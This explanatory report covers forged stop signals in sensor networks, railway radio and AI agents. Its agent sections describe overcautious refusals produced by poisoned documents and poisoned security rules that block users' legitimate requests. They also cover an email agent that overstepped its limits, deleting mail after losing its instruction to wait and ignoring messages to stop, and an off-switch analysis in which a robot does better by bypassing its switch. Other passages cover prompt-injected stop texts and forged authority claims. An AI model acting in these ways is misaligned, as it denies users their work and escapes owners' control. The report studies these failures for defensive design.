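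False identities are even harder to handle. In a Sybil attack, one adversary can supply most of the sensors in a neighbourhood, and a sensor that has lost its reputation can return under a new name. Reputation and joint decisions work only if identities last, so the network has to authenticate its sensors and make new identities hard to get (a later section discusses this for AI agents). Giving newcomers little weight also helps, though it discounts legitimate ones for a while. Authentication can't establish that a registered sensor's reports are true.

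### Networks without a fusion centre

In some networks, sensors exchange readings only with their neighbours. Each one repeatedly adjusts its own value towards theirs until all the sensors agree. If sensor $i$ starts with a measurement $Y_i$ and a weight $w_i$, the value they agree on is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and each sensor compares this with a threshold to decide whether the channel is busy.

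Distributed consensus-based sensing avoids dependence on one central node. But in *Vulnerability and Protection for Distributed Consensus-based Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2012), Yan, Li and colleagues consider networks that use it highly vulnerable and very difficult to defend. A false measurement spreads to every sensor. In one of Kallas's simulations, two false sensors out of 20 made the whole network detect a primary user that was absent.

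Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney (2015), in *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks*, identify a further weakness in the conventional method, which lets each sensor set its own weight. The weight should reflect the quality of the sensor's signal, but a false sensor can exaggerate its weight as well as its measurement. Other sensors can't detect this from the weight alone, because an honest sensor could have chosen the same value.

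In the example, two false sensors out of six are enough to blind the network. Fewer than half are enough because the sensors exchange measurements instead of single bits. A false bit can only cancel a true one, but a false measurement can be any size, and the larger it is, the fewer false sensors are needed. The analysis also assumes that the false sensors know the true state of the channel.

Large falsifications are easier to spot, so Kallas's defence censors extreme measurements. An older scheme discards the value furthest from the local average at each step. Kailkhura and colleagues note that this scheme can handle only one false sensor, and that it discards a value even when no sensor is false.

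In one proposal, each sensor estimates which of its neighbours are false and how they distort their measurements, then adjusts their weights to match. An adversary would therefore need to control most of an honest sensor's neighbours to discredit it. How much protection this gives depends on how well connected the network is. In the proposal's six-sensor example, three sensors have only one neighbour each, so a single false sensor can be the majority of a sensor's neighbours.

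## Stop commands sent by radio to trains

Most of the evidence so far on forged radio signals comes from simulations and staged attacks, but railways have a record of real cases. Many railways let a radio message stop a train in an emergency, and people have sent such messages when there was no emergency.

### Poland

Poland's older train radio has a function called radio-stop, which applies a train's emergency brake. The news site Notes from Poland (2023) reported that the signal was neither encrypted nor authenticated, so forging it didn't require breaking into any system.

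On the night of 25 August 2023, forged radio signals in north-west Poland delayed more than 20 services. That Sunday, according to AP's *Poland is investigating disruptions to train traffic from unauthorized radio signals*, two men halted five passenger trains and a freight train near Białystok, in the north-east. Police arrested both men the same day, and one was a police officer. That Tuesday, Reuters reported another 25 stopped trains in four regions. Some of the transmissions included the Russian national anthem. A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election, while a Polish cybersecurity site described the incidents as most likely pranks.

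Nobody was hurt, and the stops were usually short. The then head of PKP PLK, the company that runs the tracks, told Radio Kraków that dispatchers had started checking each alarm with the driver immediately, and that trains moved on within minutes if it was false. But the abuse continued. In April 2025, Poland's internal security agency announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year (ABW, 2025).

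Poland is replacing radio-stop with emergency calls over GSM-R, a digital railway radio standard used in much of Europe. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that the railway could switch off the old signal completely only once the new network was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The equipment was in place on about 1,600 kilometres of line, the current project covered about 13,800, and the ministry couldn't give an end date. In the meantime, PKP PLK planned to study a version of the old signal that would be harder for outsiders to imitate, and it had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use it.

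The new radio went into full service on the first lines in December 2025. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced more lines for March 2026, bringing the total to about 1,500 kilometres, or roughly a ninth of the planned length. In July, according to Telecompaper's *Polish railway carrier PKP PLK gets 9 bids for contract*, the company was still choosing a contractor to extend the network and finish work already under way. In October it completed radio tests on the main line from Warsaw to the south. The old signal will therefore probably stay in use on much of the network for years.

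### Taiwan

On Taiwan's high-speed railway, the driver decides whether to brake. At 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, the control centre received a general alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance worker's handheld radio. According to the indictment, as reported in *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (張, 2026), the central system automatically relayed the alarm to drivers near the sender, and they braked by hand. Four trains lost a total of 48 minutes.

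The operator's first statement, published in the Taipei Times (2026) on 1 May, mentioned three trains. Four days later, the Taipei Times (2026) reported four. The fourth train was running empty, so it was easy to leave out of a count of disrupted services.

The trains had drivers, but this gave no protection against the forgery because the drivers followed procedure and stopped. Control-centre staff exposed the forgery by checking afterwards. They called the sender back and got contradictory answers before the sender ended the call. They also confirmed that all the company's own handsets were in place and working, and went to the police the next day. heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* reports that police found the suspect through the radio system's logs and surveillance cameras.

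李 (2026) reports in *高鐵無線電遭盜接 鐵道局揪3缺失* that the railway regulator's inspection found failings in how the operator monitored the radio system, managed the radios' identification codes, and kept custody of handsets. The operator has since added an automatic check for one identity appearing in two places within a short time, recalled every handset to give it a new random code, and tightened its custody rules. These repairs suggest that the system relied heavily on an identification code, which shows who a radio claims to be without proving it, although a legislator had said that the student cracked seven layers of verification. The regulator also recommended stronger authentication. In September the operator said it was adding an encrypted identity check, which would go live once finished.

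Prosecutors indicted the student on 7 October and asked for a two-year sentence. They say he acted out of curiosity about radio technology, though he had earlier said he pressed the button by accident. The operator reported the stoppage to the railway regulator that night, but nobody notified Taiwan's transport safety board, and the ministry said it would discuss whether such incidents should be reportable. If other countries have similar gaps, official accident statistics will undercount forged stops.

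### The United States

On many American trains, a radio device on the last car sends brake-pressure readings to the locomotive. The device can also receive a command to apply the brakes from the rear, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. In July 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on this radio link under the identifier CVE-2025-1727. The latest version, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, dates from 18 September 2025.

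The messages carry only a checksum, a number calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect accidental errors. The calculation uses no secret key, so an attacker can forge a message with a valid checksum. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, states that the protocol lacks authentication. CISA warns that a forged command could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. Brake failure is worse because the train then can't respond to a genuine stop command.

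CISA knew of no attacks, and the flaw can't be exploited over the internet. One of its officials told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to the tracks, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. But Neil Smith, one of the two researchers credited in the advisory, says an attack would work from a very long distance. The evidence comes from laboratory work. According to Smith, the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, wanted proof from real trains, but this was hard to provide given what could go wrong.

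This dispute helps explain why disclosure took so long. Smith found the flaw in 2012, and he and a predecessor of CISA spent several years trying to get it fixed. The association called a 2016 magazine article about his findings inaccurate. Eric Reuter, the other credited researcher, found the flaw independently in 2018 and presented it at a security conference. Smith resubmitted his findings in 2024, which led to the advisory. He later learned that someone had first reported the weakness to the association in 2005.

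The existing devices have to be replaced, since Siemens says no software fix is planned for them. About 70,000 units need upgrading. The association announced in May 2025 that replacement would start in 2026, but according to SC Media, Smith said the new systems would not be ready until 2027. He told CyberInsider that the full replacement could take five to seven years, which would keep some old devices in service into the early 2030s.

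### Who should be able to stop a train

An emergency stop should work for anyone who sees danger. A track worker who finds a broken rail may have very little time, and people could die if a security check rejects the alarm. That is a good reason to leave the signal without a security check, as Poland did, and accept some abuse.

How common forged alarms must be before a check is worthwhile depends on how reliable the check is. Suppose it blocks every forged alarm but also rejects one genuine alarm in 100. If missing a genuine alarm is 99 times worse than a needless stop, the check is worthwhile once forged alarms are about as common as genuine ones. For trains, the ratio is probably higher than 99, since a missed alarm can mean a collision and a needless stop usually means a short delay. If a missed alarm is 10,000 times worse, forged alarms have to outnumber genuine ones by 100 to one before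 the check is worthwhile. At that same ratio, a check that rejects only one genuine alarm in 10,000 is worthwhile once forged alarms are as common as genuine ones.

If a handset authenticates itself when it joins the network, the person raising the alarm doesn't have to prove anything and can simply press the button. According to Railway News' *What is GSM-R?*, a driver on GSM-R presses a red button, and the network interrupts other calls to broadcast a stop to all trains in the area. PKP PLK expects GSM-R to greatly reduce unauthorised alarms. A passer-by without a railway radio is no worse off, since they never had a legitimate way to use radio-stop and can still telephone. The remaining risks are stolen handsets and genuine ones that fail to register, perhaps because their keys have expired.

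The other option is to obey first and check afterwards, as the Polish and Taiwanese railways did. This shortens needless stops without making trains more likely to ignore a genuine alarm. But each forgery still stops trains, and if false alarms become routine, dispatchers may clear genuine ones too quickly.

### When stopping is dangerous

Pawlik (2018), in *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego*, explains that the GSM-R emergency call isn't connected to the brakes. The standard's designers considered automatically braking every train in an area but rejected the idea. Their reasons included the cost of rebuilding and reapproving trains, the disruption to traffic, and the danger of stopping a train on a viaduct or bridge or in a tunnel. A burning train, for example, should usually leave a tunnel before it stops.

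Officials have disagreed about how dangerous the forged stops in Poland were. PKP PLK said the 2023 incidents posed no threat to passengers, while ABW said the man in Wrocław had created a risk of a large-scale disaster. ABW was announcing an arrest and gave no details of a near miss, so its statement is weak evidence of the risk. The designers' objection to automatic braking carries more weight because it applies even to genuine alarms.

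The earlier rule gave a threshold of 1 percent when missing a genuine signal ($H$) was 99 times worse than a needless stop ($D$). For a train, $D$ depends on where it is. If stopping on a bridge raises $D$ to a quarter of $H$, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{H/4}{H/4+H} = 20\%$$

A receiver wired to the brakes needs the train's position to make this distinction. A driver can make it and may be able to clear the bridge before stopping, but may also be slow or incapacitated. Pawlik reports that Polish drivers and accident investigators wanted to keep automatic braking. His proposed "Radiostop 2.0" would track each train's position, brake trains only in the danger area, and exclude places where an automatic stop would be unsafe. It would also be more precise than the GSM-R call, which covers an area set by radio cell boundaries and can reach trains 40 to 50 kilometres away.

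### Designs in which silence means stop

Dead-man designs protect against a blocked stop command by making the train stop when a signal is missing. They are named after a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed, so that the train brakes if the driver collapses. In the radio version, the train needs continuing permission to move. ETCS Level 2, a European signalling system, sends these permissions over GSM-R, the railway radio network, so trains that depend on the system can't run without that network.

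Jamming stops the train, so an attacker who wants to keep it moving has to forge or replay a permission. Authentication protects against forged permissions, the more dangerous attack here, but it doesn't prevent jamming, which requires no key or knowledge of the messages' content.

Designers can make the train tolerate short gaps, though this helps much more against bad reception than against jamming. If a permission arrives every second and 1 percent are lost at random, a train that stops at the first gap will stop needlessly about every 100 seconds. If it waits for five losses in a row, random loss will stop it about once in 300 years of running. Real losses come in bursts, so needless stops would be more frequent than that. But a jammer can still stop the train by transmitting for five seconds. The wait also means that a train at 300 kilometres an hour travels more than 400 metres before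 it reacts to a real loss of permission.

Even without ETCS, operators may treat a radio failure as a reason to stop trains. After a GSM-R fault disrupted trains across southern England in May 2026, Sear wrote that the only responsible choice for operators who doubt the link is to reduce or halt services until engineers trust it to carry instructions and emergency calls. In Germany, a radio failure on the night of 23 June 2026 halted trains nationwide for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). That stoppage was far larger than any caused by the forged alarms in Poland or Taiwan. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Megastörung bei der Deutschen Bahn* reports that the railway traced the failure to an equipment swap and ruled out an attack.

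The German trains already under way continued to the nearest station, where staff held them, so passengers weren't stranded on bridges or in tunnels. A train can do this only if it has a safe way to keep moving without the radio, such as trackside signals. Poland is preparing to test ETCS Level 2 on its main line to the south. Under that system, the radio carries the permission to move as well as the emergency calls. Forging an emergency stop there should become harder, but losing the radio will be enough to stop the trains.

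## Stop instructions placed in what an AI agent reads

An attacker may be able to stop an AI agent with text alone, without the transmitter needed to forge a rail alarm, because the agent receives its instructions and the contents of web pages in the same sequence of tokens. Anyone who can write something the agent will read can try to halt it. For a while, one public string of characters reliably halted a widely used family of models.

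### The refusal test string

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers that can cut off a response partway through if it appears to break the company's policies. The developer's application then receives the incomplete response with a code marking it as a refusal. Without an artificial trigger, developers would have to write a prompt that actually broke the policies to test whether their software handles this correctly. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* therefore offered a test string that triggered a refusal.

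The string worked no matter who supplied it, so opening a web page or file that contained it ended Claude's session. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, describes this as a risk created by applications that put untrusted text into prompts, not as a vulnerability in Claude. But reading untrusted text is much of what people use agents for. A setting in the request, separate from the prompt, would have allowed developers to run the same test without letting web pages trigger it.

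The refusals could also continue after the agent left the page. The string stayed in the conversation history sent to the model at every turn, so every later request failed too. Anthropic told developers to remove the refused turn before continuing. An application that stored and replayed conversations without removing that turn could keep failing until an operator intervened.

Some site owners wanted this effect. Aphyr, a blogger who was getting a lot of spam written by language models, added the string to every page of the blog and posted a picture of Claude pausing a chat when asked about one of the pages. Unlike robots.txt, the string was an opt-out that Claude couldn't disregard. But it stopped readers who wanted a summary as well as spammers, and it worked only on Claude. It also didn't take effect immediately, because Claude often used a cached copy of a page instead of fetching it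 again.

An automated reviewer is a more worrying target. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers a system that uses Claude to assess documents or source code. If the material under review contains the string, the run ends before any checks happen, and the record can look like a normal completion. Stopping is unsafe here because the agent is the safeguard. Olejnik recommends that the software mark such an assessment as incomplete and retry it another way. Anthropic warns developers in its current documentation that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it.

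Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. The current version of the documentation page no longer includes the string.

### KILLBENCH

Ordinary wording can stop agents too. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) of POSTECH, a South Korean university, asked whether a website could use such wording to halt agents that are doing harm. They first posted their benchmark, KILLBENCH, in November 2025 and revised it in 2026.

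The benchmark runs agents on simulated websites. Its 550 harmful prompts cover eight kinds of misuse, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal data and scanning sites for security flaws. The prompts use ten known techniques for bypassing a model's refusals, because an agent that refuses at the start never reaches the stop text. Another 250 benign tasks serve as a control.

Lee and colleagues compared a direct order to stop, a legal notice, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to cause refusals, and AutoGuard, a text that an automated search had selected. They placed the text on the second page each agent visited. They ran Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 in three configurations, with agents that used only text, agents that also used images, and agents told in advance to ignore any stop message on a page. A fourth configuration used an "uncensored"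 Qwen 3.5, a version with its safety training removed.

The main measure leaves out runs in which the agent refused before it saw the text:

$$\text{halting rate} = \frac{\text{share of runs that stop on seeing the text}}{1-\text{share that refuse beforehand}}$$

The best result came from AutoGuard against image-using agents on Grok-4.3. In 4.73 percent of runs the agent refused beforehand, and in 93.47 percent it stopped on seeing the text. The halting rate is therefore 93.47/95.27, or 98.11 percent. Averages over the models are much lower:

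| Agent configuration | AutoGuard | Direct order | Legal notice | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 56.8% | 62.9% | 29.6% | 4.6% |
| Text and images | 70.0% | 70.7% | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| Told to ignore stop messages | 16.4% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Uncensored (one model) | 39.5% | 36.4% | 0.2% | 0% |

The third row matters most for stopping a malicious agent, because its operator can warn it against stop messages in advance. On Grok-4.3, the direct order stopped 85 percent of all text-only runs but only 6 percent when the agent had been warned. AutoGuard's rate fell from 71 to 31 percent. Honest operators are less likely to give this warning, so stop messages work better on their agents than on malicious ones.

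Before seeing the text, the uncensored model never refused a harmful prompt, yet it obeyed more than a third of the direct orders to stop. Whether a model stops when a page tells it to therefore doesn't depend only on safety training. The legal notice had almost no effect on this model, and Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the safety training also removed its tendency to defer to the law.

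Halting rates varied widely between models. Across all four texts, they averaged 46.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 8.9 percent for Gemma 4. The effect is easiest to attribute to the text for Grok-4.3, which completed 92.7 percent of the harmful runs without any stop text and 1.8 percent in the best AutoGuard result. GPT-5.2 completed only 37.8 percent of harmful runs without any stop text, so some of its halts may be refusals that would have happened anyway. However, in the text-only configuration, it cited AutoGuard's text in its reasoning in about 90 percent of halts, which is evidence that the text caused them. The figure was about 20 percent for GPT-5.2 agents told to ignore stop messages.

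Each result comes from a single run of the prompts, so small differences between the texts mean little. The researchers guaranteed that any agent that got past the start of the task would see the text. Real agents may never visit the page, or may drop the text when processing it, so a site owner should expect agents to stop less often. The benchmark measures whether the agent stops, not whether a harmful task would have succeeded.

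### Text that stops whatever reads it

The larger problem appeared in the benign tasks, which Lee and colleagues ran only on GPT-5.2 to save money. The middle column below gives the share of all harmful runs on that model in which the agent stopped when it saw the text, averaged over three configurations.

| Stop text | Harmful runs halted | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
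| Direct order | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| Optimised string | 6.12% | 48.39% |

The direct order and the legal notice stopped nearly all legitimate work. Lee and colleagues conclude that the text stops any agent that reads it, and they call the effect of these two a denial of service rather than a kill switch. AutoGuard did better, which the researchers attribute to its effect depending partly on the agent's task. It still eliminated almost three quarters of the benign successes. The optimised string halted few harmful runs but lowered the benign success rate by 30 percentage points, so a text can disrupt an agent's work without reliably stopping the agent.

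How much this matters depends on who visits the site. Suppose one visiting agent in 100 is malicious and all behave like those in the table. In 100 visits, AutoGuard would have about a 50% chance of stopping the one harmful run and would ruin about 56 benign tasks. It would be worth using only if the site owner valued stopping one harmful run more than completing 112 benign tasks. That might be reasonable for a page that exports customer records. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting stop text to such pages, including those for account settings and payments.

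A text whose effect depends on the agent's task would be a better solution, but the paper leaves this as an open problem. Such a text would have to work even when the agent's operator controls how the task is described, and the harmful prompts in KILLBENCH already disguise their tasks.

### Refusals as denial of service

A stop text doesn't have to be selective to be useful to a saboteur. Researchers have studied refusals as a way to deny service since at least 2024, when two groups attacked different parts of the systems around language models.

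One target was retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a model, which uses them to answer a question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted document could make such a system refuse to answer a chosen question, with the stated reason that it lacked information or that an answer would be unsafe. The paper's main method blocked between 28 and 73 percent of questions that the system had previously answered, depending on the model, the collection and the type of refusal. The planted documents never turned up in searches for other questions, so the system otherwise appeared to work normally.

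A business could use this to keep bad reviews out of an automated summary. Unlike a wrong answer, a refusal contains no claim that the user can check against other sources. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable. They think this is partly because reluctance to answer raises a model's score, and the attack exploits that reluctance.

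Most of the tests used small models that are now old. A document built to block one model rarely worked on another, with success rates of 19 percent at most. In a small trial of ten questions, attacks aimed directly at GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time. These results show that the weakness exists, but not how often attacks would succeed against today's systems.

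The other target was the safety filter, a separate model that screens requests before the main model answers them. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes short, harmless-looking text that caused Llama Guard 3, a Meta filter, to block more than 97 percent of legitimate requests. The attacker needed full access to a copy of the filter and a way to alter the template that the victim's software adds to each request. Someone with that much access could break the software directly, but a wrongly triggered filter is harder to recognise as sabotage. In a different attack, the researchers corrupted the additional training of a ChatGPT model so that the model refused 78 percent of requests.

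Newer defences that learn from attacks can cause lasting refusals. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested SED, which analyses harmful episodes and writes rules to prevent similar ones. They planted an instruction that led an agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly flagged the harm but often wrote a rule against membership changes in general, so the agent began refusing its own user's requests to add people.

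Before the planted episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks across ten runs. Afterwards it completed 18 (36 percent), and every run was affected. In a second batch it completed 52 percent. Performance on unrelated tasks didn't drop, and SED still blocked the original attack every time, so a security test alone would not have revealed the problem. The rule stayed in memory, though its effect weakened as legitimate work accumulated. As with radar detection in Wi-Fi equipment, one event caused a long period of unnecessary yielding.

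The attack works only if the agent obeys the planted instruction. Three current models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted it, which left SED with no harmful episode to learn from. But Noor and Jiang found that even without an attacker, SED sometimes judged legitimate behaviour harmful and wrote restrictive rules. Testing each new rule against legitimate requests before saving it reduced the problem. In ten poisoned runs, this check narrowed nine overly broad rules and failed on one.

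### The off-switch game

Forged stops also weaken one of the standard arguments for building machines that accept being switched off. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in a paper of that name, a robot is considering an action of uncertain value $U$ to a person. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows the action's value and stops only bad ones, waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

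$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$$

The left side is the average result when the person blocks every action with a negative value. The right side is the best the robot can do alone.

Suppose the action has a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 on average, and waiting is worth 0.9, so the robot should let the person use the switch. This assumes that only this person can press it. If a forger also blocks a fraction $f$ of the good actions, waiting is worth only $0.9(1-f)$, which is less than 0.8 once $f$ exceeds one in nine. A robot that reasons this way then does better by bypassing the switch, which means the genuine owner can't stop it either.

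Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) addresses a different problem. A machine that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them out, and the paper describes ways of learning that keep interruptions from influencing what the machine comes to prefer. This is desirable if the interruptions come from its operator. But the machine also won't learn to avoid a prankster who interrupts it, so its designers have to keep forged signals out by other means.

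### Stop instructions lost by accident

Both theories also assume that the stop signal reaches the machine. An AI agent can receive a stop signal, obey it for a while and then lose it, even when no adversary is involved.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces the history with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. Engineers call this compaction. The agent loses any instruction that the summary omits, unless that instruction is also stored elsewhere.

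In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot in which the agent carries on through several messages telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records the case. Compaction may explain the lost instruction, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages.

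Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a different model in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in two of those. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

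Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept 17 percent of such standing instructions. That figure is probably too low for everyday use, since Wang and colleagues inserted a single instruction into about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated material. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that 81 percent of users' instructions in 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover what to build from the files it has already written, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

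The losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the last. In a separate benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Salle and colleagues didn't find that this caused cheating, since the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

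*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour. Chen gave agents a rule and later asked them to do something it prohibited. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in view, but they broke it 30 percent of the time after their context was compacted into a summary. Agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept. The quality of the summary mattered more than which model used it. A GLM-5.1 agent broke company rules in 7 percent of trials when working from its own summaries and in 53 percent when working from DeepSeek's.

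Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use. The difference between types of rule matters more. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules that match a model's own training, such as not revealing private data. An instruction to wait for approval is more like a company policy. Assistants normally delete old email, so without the instruction little would stop the model from doing it.

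Software can prevent much of this loss by keeping such instructions outside the summary. Rules in the system prompt survived in Chen's tests because the software didn't summarise that part. Copying a rule back into the history after every compaction eliminated violations in the main experiment, although Chen found cases where a simple version of this fails. A tool by Wang and colleagues that extracts standing instructions and appends them to the summary preserved more than 90 percent of them. Any such tool has to distinguish the user's instructions from text the agent has only read. Otherwise it could preserve a planted stop order indefinitely, as replayed histories did with the refusal test string.

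## Claims of authority made to AI agents

Most of the stop texts in the last section relied on their wording alone. A forger can also name a false sender, such as the agent's owner or the company that made the model. The agent can't verify the sender from the text, because whoever wrote the message also wrote the claim. It needs the software around it to offer another way to check, just as a bank customer can check a suspicious call by hanging up and ringing the number on the back of the card.

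In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) notes that an attacker chooses every word of an untrusted message, including any job title or priority marking, but normally doesn't control the software that runs the model (the host). The host labels each message with the role of its source, such as user or tool, and can verify a message before the model reads it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

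OpenAI relies heavily on the host's labels. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or its own system messages |
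| Developer | The customer who builds an application on the model |
| User | The person using the application |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, attached files and the model's own earlier messages |

An instruction's level of authority depends on the role of the message that contains it, and the application sets that role. A user who claims to work for OpenAI therefore has only a user's authority, and a web page containing the same claim has none.

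No sender can lift the root rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a special testing mode and tells the model to ignore its safety rules. The model should still refuse to produce prohibited content, even though only OpenAI can send system messages. A forged permission is therefore useless, however convincing it is. But this defense works only for prohibitions that nobody has a legitimate reason to lift. OpenAI can't protect an agent from forged stop orders in the same way, because somebody has to be able to stop the agent.

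The ranking is less clear when users delegate some of their authority to outside text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an October 2025 clarification that a model may treat relevant tool results as having implicit authority if this matches what the user wants. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature normally expects the agent to follow the instructions in the project's own files. The model has to judge how far to trust each source, and OpenAI advises giving a random web page no trust.

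In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include orders to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The agent should ask the user before doing anything. It has a good chance of noticing the problem because these orders look wrong for a security page. An order to pause all account changes until further notice would look much more ordinary.

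In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The section on the first value, faithfulness to human intent, includes an updated chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 levels are therefore probably still a fair guide.

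Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and priorities that the company wants its Claude models to have. Claude should give weight to the instructions of its "principals" and act on their behalf. The principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Anthropic's platform) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not strictly, since operators can't remove certain protections that users have. Claude should treat instructions in an email or a web page as information, not as orders.

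Under Claude's constitution, Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking to Anthropic, and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. This leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's levels of authority do. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, but they generally prefer judgement because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, lists claims of authority among the questions the constitution leaves open.

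Under its constitution, Claude should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop an action. It should comply with such an order even if it is confident in its reasons for carrying on. Askell and colleagues explain that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views without anybody knowing, and people need to be able to correct it. That is a good reason not to let a model argue its way out of a stop order. But the rule also means that once Claude has accepted a forger as a sanctioned person, its own doubts about the order aren't supposed to lead it to resist. The rule doesn't require Claude to obey an impostor, but Claude has to recognise the impostor for that to help.

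### Less proof for restraint than for permission

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should apply more scrutiny to requests that unlock behaviour than to requests to be more careful. OpenAI's 2025 rules have a similar effect in a different way. Under those rules, the model should follow instructions in tool results if they are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask first if they might be intended but could have serious side effects. A request to stop will usually look low-risk. The model should also default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict.

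The earlier threshold rule supports this asymmetry. Let $G$ be the harm from acting on a false permission and $L$ the loss from refusing a genuine one. By the same reasoning as for stop signals, an agent should act on a permission only if the probability $p$ that it is genuine satisfies

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If acting on a false permission does 99 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one, an agent should act on a permission only when it is at least 99 percent sure the message is genuine. If ignoring a genuine stop order does 99 times as much harm as stopping needlessly, the agent should obey a stop order that has even a 1 percent chance of being genuine. An agent that thinks a message is as likely to be fake as genuine should therefore refuse it if it is a permission and obey it if it is a stop order.

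This limits the harm that forged permissions can do, but makes it very easy to stop an agent with a forged order. Needless stops also have real downsides. Askell and colleagues write that from Anthropic's perspective, unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'".

The asymmetry is easiest to defend when the request needs no authority. Any user may ask a chatbot not to swear, so a user gains nothing by pretending to be the operator. Agents, however, also read messages from people they don't work for. A supplier might pose as a purchasing agent's owner and tell it to suspend orders from a rival, which would harm the owner even though the request only asks for restraint.

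Holding back also isn't always the safer choice, as with the automated reviewers in the last section. An agent that stops between two linked steps, such as taking money from one account and paying it into another, can leave things worse than if it had finished or never begun. For these agents, $D$ may be close to or above $H$, which would put the threshold for obeying a stop order at about one half or higher.

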